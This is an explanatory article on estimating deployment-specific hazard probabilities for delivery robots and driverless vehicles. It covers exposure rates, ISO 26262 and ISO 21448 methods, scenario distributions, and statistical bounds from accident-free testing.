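# Estimating the probability that an embodied AI system will meet dangerous conditions in a particular deployment, before release

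## What is a deployment-specific hazard probability?

A deployment-specific hazard probability is the probability that a robot, drone or driverless vehicle will meet a particular dangerous condition during a stated amount of operation in a particular place. An example is the probability that a child will run into the path of a delivery robot during one working day in one district of a town. Developers and regulators need such estimates before release because a machine's danger depends on where it operates as well as how well it performs. A robot that responds badly to running children may do no harm for years in a business park but injure someone within weeks beside a school.

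### The basic terms

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes embodied AI systems as AI models combined with physical plants, where "plant" is the engineering term for the machinery under control. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of robot capabilities, lists food delivery, warehouse transport and inspection among the jobs that such machines already do. They do not yet do most industrial and household tasks. A pavement robot that carries takeaway meals can illustrate the other terms.

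The robot's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, for example on the pavements of one town, in daylight, without snow. A deployment is narrower. It is the use of one version of the robot for one purpose in a specified place, times and conditions, such as lunch deliveries in the old town on weekdays. Two deployments within the same ODD can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

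A dangerous condition is a circumstance that can lead to harm if the system responds badly, such as a child running into the robot's path. A Scientific American article on humanoid robots mentions uneven sidewalks, slippery stairs and people who rush by. Exposure is how often a deployment presents a given dangerous condition, for instance 2 running children per 1,000 hours. The conditional failure probability is the probability that the system responds unsafely once the condition has arisen. For a robot that fails to stop for one running child in 1,000, it is 0.001. Harm is the injury or damage that an unsafe response may cause, such as a broken wrist. There may be no harm if the child jumps aside or the robot is moving too slowly to hurt anyone.

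### From exposure to harm

These quantities combine into a single rate for a deployment *d*:

$$\text{harm rate}(d)=\sum_i \text{exposure}(i,d)\times P(\text{unsafe response}\mid i,d)\times P(\text{harm}\mid \text{unsafe response},i,d)$$

The sum runs over every dangerous condition *i*. An analyst must assign each encounter to only one condition. Otherwise, a child who runs out under a low sun will count twice. The hazard probability belongs to the exposure factor, and the other two factors describe what happens after the condition arises.

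A hypothetical delivery robot fails once in 1,000 encounters with a running child, and we assume for simplicity that every such failure ends in a collision. Children run into its path 2 times per 1,000 hours in a quiet district and 40 times per 1,000 hours in a busy one.

| | Quiet district | Busy district |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per 1,000 hours (exposure) | 2 | 40 |
| Conditional failure probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
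| Collisions per million hours | 2 | 40 |
| Probability of at least one encounter in 8 hours | 1.6% | 27% |
| Probability of at least one encounter in 1,000 hours | 86% | over 99.9% |

A fleet of 100 such robots, each working ten hours every day, would accumulate 365,000 hours in a year. The operator should expect less than one collision a year in the quiet district and about 15 in the busy one. If one collision in ten injures the child, the harm rate is 0.2 injuries per million hours in the quiet district and 4 in the busy one. To make the busy district as safe as the quiet one, the developer could cut the failure probability to 1 in 20,000, or the operator could reduce exposure, perhaps by keeping the robots indoors when school lets out.

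The last two rows of the table convert exposure, which is a rate, into a hazard probability. If encounters arrive independently at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one in *T* hours is 1 − e^(−λT). Children tend to come in groups, so the real share of days without an encounter would be somewhat higher than the formula gives. A hazard probability means little unless the amount of operation is also stated, as the bottom row shows. Over 1,000 hours an encounter is likely in either district, and the twentyfold difference between them almost disappears from the percentages.

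For simplicity, the example holds the conditional failure probability constant. But parked vans may hide more of the children in the busy district, and the robot may then fail more often per encounter. This is why *d* appears in all three factors of the formula.

### Per hour, per mile, per flight or per task

The comparison between two places can depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose the robot completes four deliveries an hour in the quiet district but only two in the busy one, where it waits at crossings. The robot meets 20 times as many running children per hour in the busy district, but 40 times as many per delivery, because each delivery there takes twice as long. A resident who shares the pavement with the robots may care about the hourly figure, while a company choosing between robots and human couriers needs the figure per delivery.

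Aviation has the same difficulty. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics appear per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours, and considers time of exposure the measure that relates best to people's lives. Time is a poor measure for some dangers, though. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, lists frequencies that a manufacturer may assume for various conditions. It gives severe gusts a frequency per flight hour (10⁻⁵), since an aeroplane can meet one at any time. It gives strong crosswinds at take-off and landing a frequency per flight (10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³, depending on the source), since a ten-hour flight has no more landings than a one-hour flight. Where a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA tells manufacturers to work out the probability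 per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the real duration, because dividing by ten hours would make the landing of a ten-hour flight look ten times safer than it is.

Converting between units also requires knowing which fleet the data came from. The FAA's list gives the frequency of exceeding the maximum operating speed as 2 × 10⁻³ per flight and 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which implies an average flight of nearly seven hours. The figures for flight conditions that call for a stall warning, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, imply an average of 1.6 hours. A manufacturer who used the conversion factor from one pair on the other would be wrong by a factor of about four.

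### Exposure depends on the system too

A system's exposure to dangerous conditions depends on how it behaves as well as where it operates. On the same road in the same traffic, a vehicle that lingers in a lorry's blind spot meets more lorries changing lanes into it than one that passes promptly. A delivery robot that travels close to doorways will have more children step out in front of it. Exposure counted from human drivers, or from last year's software, may therefore not hold for the version about to go into service.

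Where the analyst sets the start of a dangerous condition also affects exposure and the conditional failure probability. Suppose the robot slows down whenever children are near. The slowing lowers the conditional failure probability if the condition is "a child close by", but it lowers exposure if the condition is "a child one second from impact". Either definition gives the same collision rate as long as the analyst uses it for both factors. Multiplying the number of children nearby by a failure rate measured one second from impact would badly overstate the danger.

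He and colleagues build this dependence into their formula for residual risk, the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place:

$$E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]<\theta$$

Here *x* is a scenario (a sequence of events in the system's operation), and *f(x)* is a score for how unsafe its outcome is, with 0 meaning safe. *P* is the distribution of scenarios, which depends on the system's behaviour (φ) and the dynamics of its environment (π). The left-hand side is the average score over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs, and it must stay below the threshold θ.

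For simplicity, He and colleagues score every unsafe scenario as 1, so the average is a failure rate. Grouping the scenarios by dangerous condition turns this rate into a sum over conditions, in which each term is the probability of the condition times the probability of failing in it. This is the decomposition given earlier, counted per scenario instead of per hour and without the harm factor. Without that factor, a robot that brushes someone's sleeve scores the same as one that breaks someone's leg, but the general formula allows *f* to grade severity.

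He and colleagues also divide environmental variables into naturalistic and adversarial ones. Rain and the ordinary movements of pedestrians are naturalistic, and observers can count how often they occur. A driver who cuts in on purpose to see what the robot car will do is adversarial. Past counts predict such behaviour poorly, because people may do it more once they learn that it works. Exposure estimates are therefore more reliable for naturalistic variables. He and colleagues exclude hacking and other attacks on hardware or software.

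### Three ways to argue that a system is safe enough

He and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Empirical evaluation means testing the system and reporting the results. Most developers can do this, but good results don't guarantee safety in scenarios the tests missed. Deterministic proof means showing mathematically that the system is safe in every possible scenario. If this succeeds, exposure no longer matters. It has worked in simple environments, but for a vehicle in city traffic the computation can grow exponentially, and the proofs tend to be so conservative that they treat many harmless situations as unsafe. He and colleagues know of no driverless vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free on real roads.

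They favour the remaining approach, probabilistic proof, which accepts that the system will sometimes fail and aims to prove that the average in the formula stays below θ. Their plan is to prove safety outright for a set of manageable scenarios and to use statistics for everything else. Outside the proven set, they show that the residual risk is below θ if

$$\text{average failure in samples}+\text{Error}_{\Delta E}+\text{Error}_{\Delta\phi}+\text{Error}_{\Delta\pi}<\theta$$

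Error_ΔE is the sampling error from running a finite number of scenarios, which rare-event simulation can reduce. Error_Δφ is the gap between the simulated system and the real one. Error_Δπ is the gap between the simulated environment and the real one, and it includes errors in a deployment's exposure figures.

The inequality is sound and fairly elementary. But nobody can compute Error_Δφ or Error_Δπ exactly without already knowing how the real system and the real environment behave, so a developer must find upper limits for them instead. He and colleagues acknowledge that the environment gap is hard to quantify and suggest statistical techniques for estimating it. They also hold that most features of an environment stay stable over long periods, so its model needs only occasional updating, whereas every change to the system's algorithm requires a new proof. The stability assumption looks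 reasonable for road layouts but weaker for a street where a new school has just opened. For now, probabilistic proof is more a research programme than a method developers can readily apply.

In their paper, He and colleagues object to the kind of decomposition used here. Quantitative risk assessment, the established practice of listing initiating events and estimating what follows from each, relies on expert judgement, and experts disagree. They would rather sample whole scenarios from a model that learns the environment from data. Their objection has force, because a condition missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however common it is. But a learned model also depends on which data people choose, and a missing condition is harder to notice in the model than in a list. With a list, an outsider can at least ask where a particular figure came from, such as the one for running children.

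### Where the thresholds come from

A threshold is usable only if it has the same unit as the estimate. He and colleagues cite thresholds for vehicles, aircraft and manipulation robots, but none can be used directly in the formula.

One proposed limit for driverless vehicles is a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". The number comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and the global road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people was 350 times the frequency that half of them accepted for self-driving vehicles. Dividing that death rate by 350 gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent), which compares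 the Chinese answers with a survey in South Korea, explains that respondents judged statements about how many people out of a given number die in road crashes each year, so the unit is annual road deaths per person.

The figure is therefore a number of deaths per inhabitant per year, not a crash rate. In a country of 1.4 billion people, it would allow about 700 deaths a year, however far or long the vehicles drove. If every inhabitant spent an hour a day in or near such vehicles, the limit would be roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per person-hour; at half an hour a day, it would be twice that. The European figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation does account for how long the vehicles operate.

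Accepted risk also differed between countries. Half of the Korean respondents accepted 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the Chinese figure. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for human-driven cars, but the actual death rate on Chinese roads was about 90 times that. The difference between countries and the gap between stated limits and actual deaths make these limits a doubtful basis for a release decision. Liu, Wang and Vincent's more reliable finding is that people in both countries wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In China the result was similar whether the survey stated the risk per inhabitant or per kilometre.

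The FAA traces the aircraft threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10 percent of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which made 10⁻⁹ the limit for a single condition. An aeroplane with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours. The FAA states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals.

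The 10⁻⁹ limit also does not apply to every aircraft. The figure that He and colleagues use comes from the European specifications for small aeroplanes. An American table for the same category, reprinted in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2011), sets the limit for a catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁶ for light single-engine aeroplanes and reaches 10⁻⁹ only for the commuter class. More fundamentally, the figure addresses failures that engineers can treat statistically, such as worn-out parts. For design errors in complex systems, the FAA relies on disciplined development instead of a probability. When an AI model mistakes a child for a shadow while every component is working, the failure resembles a design error more than the failure of a worn-out part.

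For manipulation robots, which grasp and move objects, He and colleagues draw on Howe and Liu's article *How reliable is robotic manipulation in the real world?* (2025). The article is about reliability, which differs from safety because most failed grasps hurt nobody. To calculate from a failure rate how often a robot will endanger someone, an analyst also needs the number of grasps per hour and the share of failures that are dangerous. A warehouse arm that makes 500 grasps an hour and fails once in 10,000 grasps will fail every 20 hours on average. If one failure in 1,000 drops something where a person is standing, that will happen once in 20,000 hours on average. The share of failures that endanger someone depends on how often people stand there.

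## How are the dangerous conditions of a particular place counted?

The most direct way to measure how often a dangerous condition occurs in a deployment is to count it on site. Suppose the delivery robot's company wants to know how often the robot will meet standing water deep enough to hide the edge of a kerb. Staff steer robots around the town by remote control for 12,000 hours, and the logs show 18 such encounters, an exposure of 1.5 per 1,000 hours. How reliable this figure is depends on what the logs left out and how much chance affected the count.

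### Where the data come from

Driving logs best match the conditions the system will meet in service, because the machine that collects them moves through the place much as the finished product will. But they cover only the streets and hours that someone drove, and they omit whatever the sensors missed. For example, if the robot's camera can't make out flooded kerbs, the logs will contain too few of them.

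Roadside cameras and drones record everyone who passes, whether or not a test vehicle is there, but they cover only one junction or a few hundred metres of road, and operators seldom fly drones in heavy rain. Crash records cover whole cities over many years. However, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) notes that crash databases often hold only aggregated figures, with no information about causes. Crash records also omit any dangerous condition that people handled without a crash, such as a kerb that floods each week and that pedestrians always step around.

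Weather stations provide long, continuous records, but a station may be several kilometres away, and it measures rainfall rather than the puddles that form on the road. Road maintenance records can show which drains block and which street lamps fail, but they usually give the date of the complaint or the repair, so they don't show how long the fault lasted. Maps show where the kerbs, crossings and schools are but not how many people use them. Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps, but an engineer who knows which street floods may still be badly wrong about how often it does.

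An analyst can combine these sources to estimate flooding at low kerbs on streets where no robot has yet driven. A map gives the number of low kerbs on a route, the weather station gives the hours of heavy rain, and the logs give the share of low kerbs that flood in such rain. The estimate assumes that the drains on the new streets work about as well as those on the streets in the logs.

### From a count to a rate

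Another 12,000 hours in the same town would probably not produce exactly 18 encounters. Analysts usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) explains that this distribution gives the probability of each possible count when independent events occur at a fixed average rate. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.9 to 2.4 encounters per 1,000 hours. The lower end is the rate at which 18 or more encounters in 12,000 hours would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would.

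The interval widens quickly once the analyst splits the data. The split below is hypothetical.

| Part of the data | Hours | Encounters | Rate per 1,000 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 12,000 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Winter | 3,000 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| Autumn | 3,000 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| Spring | 3,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.4 |
| Summer | 3,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 to 1.9 |
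| A low-lying street | 500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.2 to 17.5 |
| A street with no encounters | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 7.4 |

The street with no encounters could still have a higher encounter rate than the town as a whole, since 500 hours are too few to tell. But it is also a mistake not to split the data at all. If the robots will work only in autumn and winter, the relevant figure is 15 encounters in 6,000 hours, or 2.5 per 1,000 hours, and the yearly average is too low. One compromise is a hierarchical model, which moves each street's estimate towards the average of similar streets. This narrows the intervals, but it assumes that the streets are similar.

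All these intervals assume that encounters are independent, but encounters with puddles aren't. Suppose the 18 encounters came from six storms, with three encounters each. The company has then observed only six independent events, and the interval for the yearly rate becomes roughly 0.5 to 3.3 per 1,000 hours.

### Exposure classes in ISO 26262

Car makers have long used a much coarser method. ISO 26262 is the international standard for dangers caused by faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its hazard analysis assigns each driving situation to an exposure class. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a scale from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"), and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists E1 to E4 as very low, low, medium and high probability. An annex to the standard gives two sets of bands,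 one for situations that last for some time and one for situations that occur as events.

| Class | Share of average operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | No figure | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Over 10% | Almost every drive |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* places the time bands one class lower, with under 1% as E1 and 1% to 10% as E2, so anyone comparing two ratings should check which bands each analyst used. The consultancy Kugler Maag notes that analysts often assume a passenger car operates 400 hours a year, in which case E3 covers situations that last between 4 and 40 hours a year. It also warns against confusing exposure with how often the fault occurs. For a headlight failure, exposure is the share of driving that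 happens at night.

Analysts then add the exposure class number to a number for severity and a number for controllability, meaning how hard an average driver would find it to avoid the harm. The maximum total of 10 leads to ASIL D, the level with the strictest safety requirements. Reducing the exposure class from E4 to E3 lowers a fault from ASIL D to ASIL C.

These classes are coarse for a particular deployment. A condition that occurs three times a week and one that occurs once a month both belong in E3, although the first is 13 times as frequent. The class may also not be based on data from the place. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the German car industry association has compiled a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes drawn from statistics, so analysts can look a situation up. But Electronic Design points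 out that black ice on a bridge is not equally likely in Florida and Manitoba.

The frequency bands are also based on a private driver. A condition that such a driver meets four times in 400 hours is rated E2, but a driverless taxi working 16 hours a day on the same roads would meet it 58 times a year, which is E3.

The exposure class may also reflect how often a car is on a type of road, when the danger comes from something much rarer that happens there. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports ratings of ASIL C that were mostly due to high exposure, because cars are so often on city roads and highways. A faulty cruise control is dangerous on a city road mainly at high speed, which is uncommon there. The paper argues that such ratings add needless cost. They may, but the remedy, rating narrower situations separately, can be abused. For example,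 an analyst could divide city driving, which makes up 60% of operating time, into twelve situations of 5% each. This would replace one E4 rating with twelve E3 ratings without reducing the risk.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

A driverless car can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It deals with triggering conditions, which expose a weakness in a working system. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the process. Developers first specify the system and its operational design domain (ODD). They identify hazardous behaviours, such as failing to brake, and set acceptance criteria. They then look for the weaknesses and triggering conditions that could produce each behaviour, and estimate how likely the resulting hazards are. Finally, they test the system, and after release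 they keep looking for conditions they missed.

A triggering condition is usually a combination of circumstances, such as a stopped car that an object detector misses, perhaps together with fog or an unusual paint job. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate circumstances that affect the sensors from circumstances that turn bad behaviour into harm. An obstacle's colour may affect what a camera detects but not the force of a collision, while a slippery road may look normal to the camera but lengthen the braking distance. Standing water can do both, so an analyst who counts only the puddles that confuse the camera will miss part of the danger. How long a condition lasts also matters, because a car can recover from missing an obstacle for a single camera frame but may hit it after missing it for two seconds.

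Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know of them. Developers can estimate frequencies only for known scenarios, and they must handle dangers absent from the data separately.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard does not formally define the occurrence of a triggering condition or require developers to quantify any risk, although a note describes occurrence as the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation. They also criticise the initial risk evaluation for leaving out exposure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list exposure among the things developers evaluate at that stage, but both papers agree that only severity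 and controllability decide whether a hazard needs further analysis.

An annex to the standard does contain a worked calculation, which Putze and colleagues examine. It converts an acceptable rate of harm into a permitted rate of hazardous behaviour:

$$r=\frac{a}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

The permitted rate of a hazardous behaviour, *r*, is the acceptable rate of the harm, *a*, divided by the product of three probabilities: that the behaviour happens where it can do harm (*p*₁), that nobody averts the harm (*p*₂), and that the harm is severe (*p*₃). If *a* is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the probabilities are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.001, so the system may show the behaviour 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the true value of *p*₁ is 0.5, this permitted rate is ten times too high.

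Putze and colleagues object that the calculation treats these probabilities as known from field data and independent of the system, when even a preference for highways changes how often a car follows a lorry. The calculation also covers a single hazardous behaviour, when several may lead to the same harm. Their replacement adds up every known combination of triggering condition *T*, hazardous behaviour *B* and hazardous event *E*:

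$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$$

If the list of combinations is complete, the sum is an upper limit, because it counts a harm twice when two combinations occur together. The particular place affects *P(T)* most directly. Putze and colleagues leave methods for obtaining the four factors to future work.

### Estimating likelihood with a Bayesian network

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to obtain some of these probabilities, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The paper applies the method to cases where a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails to detect nearby vehicles.

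Experts drew the first diagram. In it, weather affects the state of the road and the light, which in turn affect reflections. The lidar can miss a vehicle because of reflections, because another object is in front of the vehicle, or because part of the vehicle is outside the lidar's view. The researchers then filled in the probability tables by counting cases in the data. For example, if the data include 200 largely hidden vehicles and the lidar misses 30 of them, the probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle is 15%.

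The more original step is the search for conditions the experts had overlooked. The researchers held back a fifth of the data and used the tables to check how unusual each result in it was. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its entries were among the rarest 5%. This left under 4% of the scenes for the experts to review. Among the scenes flagged for missed vehicles, the experts saw a possible new condition in 33 and none in 29. Their suggestions included dense traffic, cars loaded on a trailer and, in eight cases, mistakes in the labels.

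Adding traffic density to the network cut the number of flagged scenes by about 25% for missed vehicles and about 50% for hidden ones, so the experts accepted it. They rejected a variable for whether the other vehicle was parked or moving, because adding it increased the number of flagged scenes. They could not decide whether city driving mattered. The data held 199,645 points from highways and 863 from urban roads.

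The method is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but Adee and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the list of conditions is complete. The network's frequencies for rain or dense traffic also come from the roads where the test car drove. For another deployment, a developer would have to replace them with local figures and argue that rain affects the lidar in the same way there.

### Giving a cut-in a rate and a distribution

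For cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane ahead, the analyst needs the distribution of speeds and gaps as well as the rate. A car that pulls in 60 metres ahead is usually harmless, but one that pulls in 3 metres ahead at a lower speed may be impossible to avoid.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) shows how to get both. Twenty experienced drivers took one instrumented car around a set route, which gave 63 hours of data. The analysis went as follows:

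1. Software labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing from moment to moment, such as "changing lane" or "leading vehicle".
2. A search picked out vehicles that became the leading vehicle while changing lane. It found 297 cut-ins.
3. Dividing by 63 hours gave a rate of 4.71 per hour. (Treating the cut-ins as independent, the 95% interval is about 4.2 to 5.3.)
4. The researchers described each cut-in by three numbers: the gap, the speed of the instrumented car, and the other car's speed as a fraction of it.
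5. They fitted a probability distribution to the 297 sets of numbers.

For the last step they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve on every observation and adds the curves up:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{Nh^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of observations, *d* the number of parameters, *K* the bell curve and *h* its width. The method needs no assumption about the overall shape of the distribution. The estimate depends heavily on the width, so the researchers chose the width that best predicted each observation from all the others.

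Cut-ins can then be classed as unforeseeable if they are rare enough. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, a limit of one unforeseeable cut-in per ten hours allows 2.1% of cut-ins to fall outside the foreseeable range. One such range includes gaps down to 3.14 metres and speeds down to 70% of the instrumented car's. If the limit is one per hundred hours, the range extends to gaps of 0.9 metres and speeds of 10% of the instrumented car's.

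These last figures come from beyond the bulk of the data, where they depend more on the bell curves than on the observations. As an alternative, de Gelder and Op den Camp tried extreme value theory, which shows that, under mild conditions, values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. They fitted this curve to the most extreme 10% of values. They applied both methods to cut-ins and to 1,300 cases in which the car ahead slowed down.

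| Edge of the foreseeable range | Limit of 0.1 per hour | Limit of 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Braking by the car ahead, kernel density | 3.01 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |
| Braking by the car ahead, extreme value theory | 2.34 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Relative speed in a cut-in, kernel density | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Relative speed in a cut-in, extreme value theory | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Part of the difference arises because the kernel method sets limits on several parameters at once, which widens each limit. Still, a car designed to handle the car ahead braking at 3.36 m/s² has a much easier task than one designed for 5.41 m/s². Extreme value theory is better justified far out in the tail, but analysts usually apply it to one parameter at a time, and 10% of 297 cut-ins is only about 30 observations.

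De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, tested a newer method, the normalizing flow, on 2,916 cut-ins from drone recordings of German highways. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation from a simple bell-shaped distribution to the distribution of the data. It handles many parameters better than kernel density estimation does. This test used four parameters: the two cars' speeds, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the gap.

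The researchers fitted both methods to part of the data and tested how well each predicted the rest. With more than 30% of the data, the flow was clearly better overall. For the most extreme cut-ins, kernel density estimation was better with up to 40% of the data, and the two were similar beyond that. The researchers then simulated how a model driver would respond to cut-ins drawn from each distribution. The estimated probability of a collision was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the flow.

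Nobody knows the true probability, so the comparison doesn't show which method is right. Kernel density estimation tends to put too much probability in the tails, and flows may put too little there. A developer who reports only one result leaves out a fortyfold uncertainty, which is far larger than the uncertainty in the rate of cut-ins.

### Conditions that occur together

Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions gives the frequency of their combination only if the conditions are independent. Suppose it rains in 10% of the robots' operating hours, it is dark in 25%, and traffic is heavy in 20%. Multiplying gives 0.5%, or 60 hours in 12,000. But this town gets much of its rain on winter afternoons, when it is already dark and people are driving home. If 40% of the rainy hours are dark and half of those have heavy traffic, the true share is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 2%, which is 240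 hours.

The estimate can also be too high. Heavy snow and children walking to school may both be common in January but seldom coincide, because the school closes when it snows heavily. Given only the three percentages, the share of hours in which all the conditions coincide could be anything from zero to 10%. The analyst has to count those hours, or use a model that represents how the conditions depend on each other, such as a Bayesian network.

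The same problem affects the details of a manoeuvre. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* that too few parameters oversimplify a scenario, while too many make their joint distribution impossible to estimate reliably. Assuming the parameters are independent would solve the second problem, but a car's speed at one moment depends on its speed a moment earlier. They instead describe each scenario in great detail, compress the description mathematically into a few new parameters, and estimate the joint distribution of those. They also criticise a common check that compares speeds and gaps separately with real traffic, because a model could pass it and still pair high speeds with the wrong gaps.

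### Using the estimates in a pass-or-fail test

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes a test that relies on these estimates. The test requires a tolerable rate λ for each level of severity, the exposure *e* of each type of scenario, and the distribution of the details within each type. The acceptable share of bad outcomes is λ/*e*. The tester draws scenarios from the distribution for that type, runs them, and compares the share of bad outcomes with λ/*e*.

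If the tolerable failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a vehicle that meets 4.71 cut-ins per hour can fail at most once in 47 million cut-ins, and a robot that meets standing water 1.5 times per 1,000 hours can fail at most once in 15,000 encounters. Across the 95% interval for the standing-water encounter rate, the robot's limit ranges from one failure in about 9,000 encounters to one in about 24,000, so a robot that fails once in 12,000 might pass or fail the assessment depending on chance in the original count.

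Myers and Saigol assume that someone else supplies the exposure figures. Their scheme applies the tolerable rate to each type of scenario separately. If a developer splits cut-ins into those from the left and those from the right, each type has a lower exposure but keeps the full tolerable rate, so the total permitted harm doubles. A regulator using the scheme would have to fix the list of scenario types in advance.

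### Judging whether there are enough data

The margin of error for a simple rate shrinks with the square root of the number of encounters, so halving it takes four times as much data. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 encounters, or 64,000 hours at the rate in the standing-water example. For the edge of a distribution, de Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that the hours of data should be roughly one divided by the threshold rate. They acknowledge that their 63 hours fall short of the 100 needed for a threshold of 0.01 per hour. Even 100 hours would provide little data on the edge, since there would be a 37% chance of seeing no case beyond the threshold.

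Analysts can also refit the model with growing portions of the data and check whether the estimate stabilizes. In the 2025 comparison, the estimated collision probability kept falling as the researchers added data, which suggests that smaller samples had overstated it. The scenario representativeness metric in the 2022 paper measures how closely generated scenarios match observed ones, so it can help detect a poor model but not observations taken from the wrong streets.

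To check whether the data covers the ODD, someone has to compare the two condition by condition. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that their data came from one route, in daytime and good weather, and that applying it to other conditions would need extra justification. Collecting more hours doesn't necessarily add conditions. A fleet of 100 robots working ten hours a day would collect 64,000 hours in 64 days, but all of them would fall in one or two seasons, and many of the fleet's encounters with standing water would come from the same few storms.

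## How much testing shows that a danger is rare?

Many dangerous events never happen during testing. Suppose the delivery robots complete their 12,000 hours without hitting anyone. Their true collision rate could be close to zero, or it could be one per 20,000 hours, since robots with that rate would still have a 55% chance of finishing the test without a collision. No test can fully rule out luck, but a developer can calculate how high the rate could be before a test without collisions becomes implausible.

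### The rule of three

If events occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 12,000 clean hours it gives an upper bound of 0.25 collisions per 1,000 hours. (For the street with no standing water in 500 hours, it gives 6 encounters per 1,000 hours. The interval given earlier ended at 7.4 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.)

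To show that a fatality rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a developer needs 30 million hours of operation without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take about 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. Even vehicles safer than the limit may fail this test. If their true fatality rate were half the limit, they would have a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%.

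The rule works for encounters as well as hours. To show that the delivery robot meets its limit of one failure in 15,000 encounters with standing water, a developer needs 45,000 encounters without a failure. Meeting that many puddles on the street would take 30 million robot-hours, but staff with a hose could stage one a minute and finish in 750 hours. This is a strong practical reason to estimate exposure and conditional failure probability separately. The staged results apply only if the puddles resemble those in the town. The same caution applies to importance sampling, which runs dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference.

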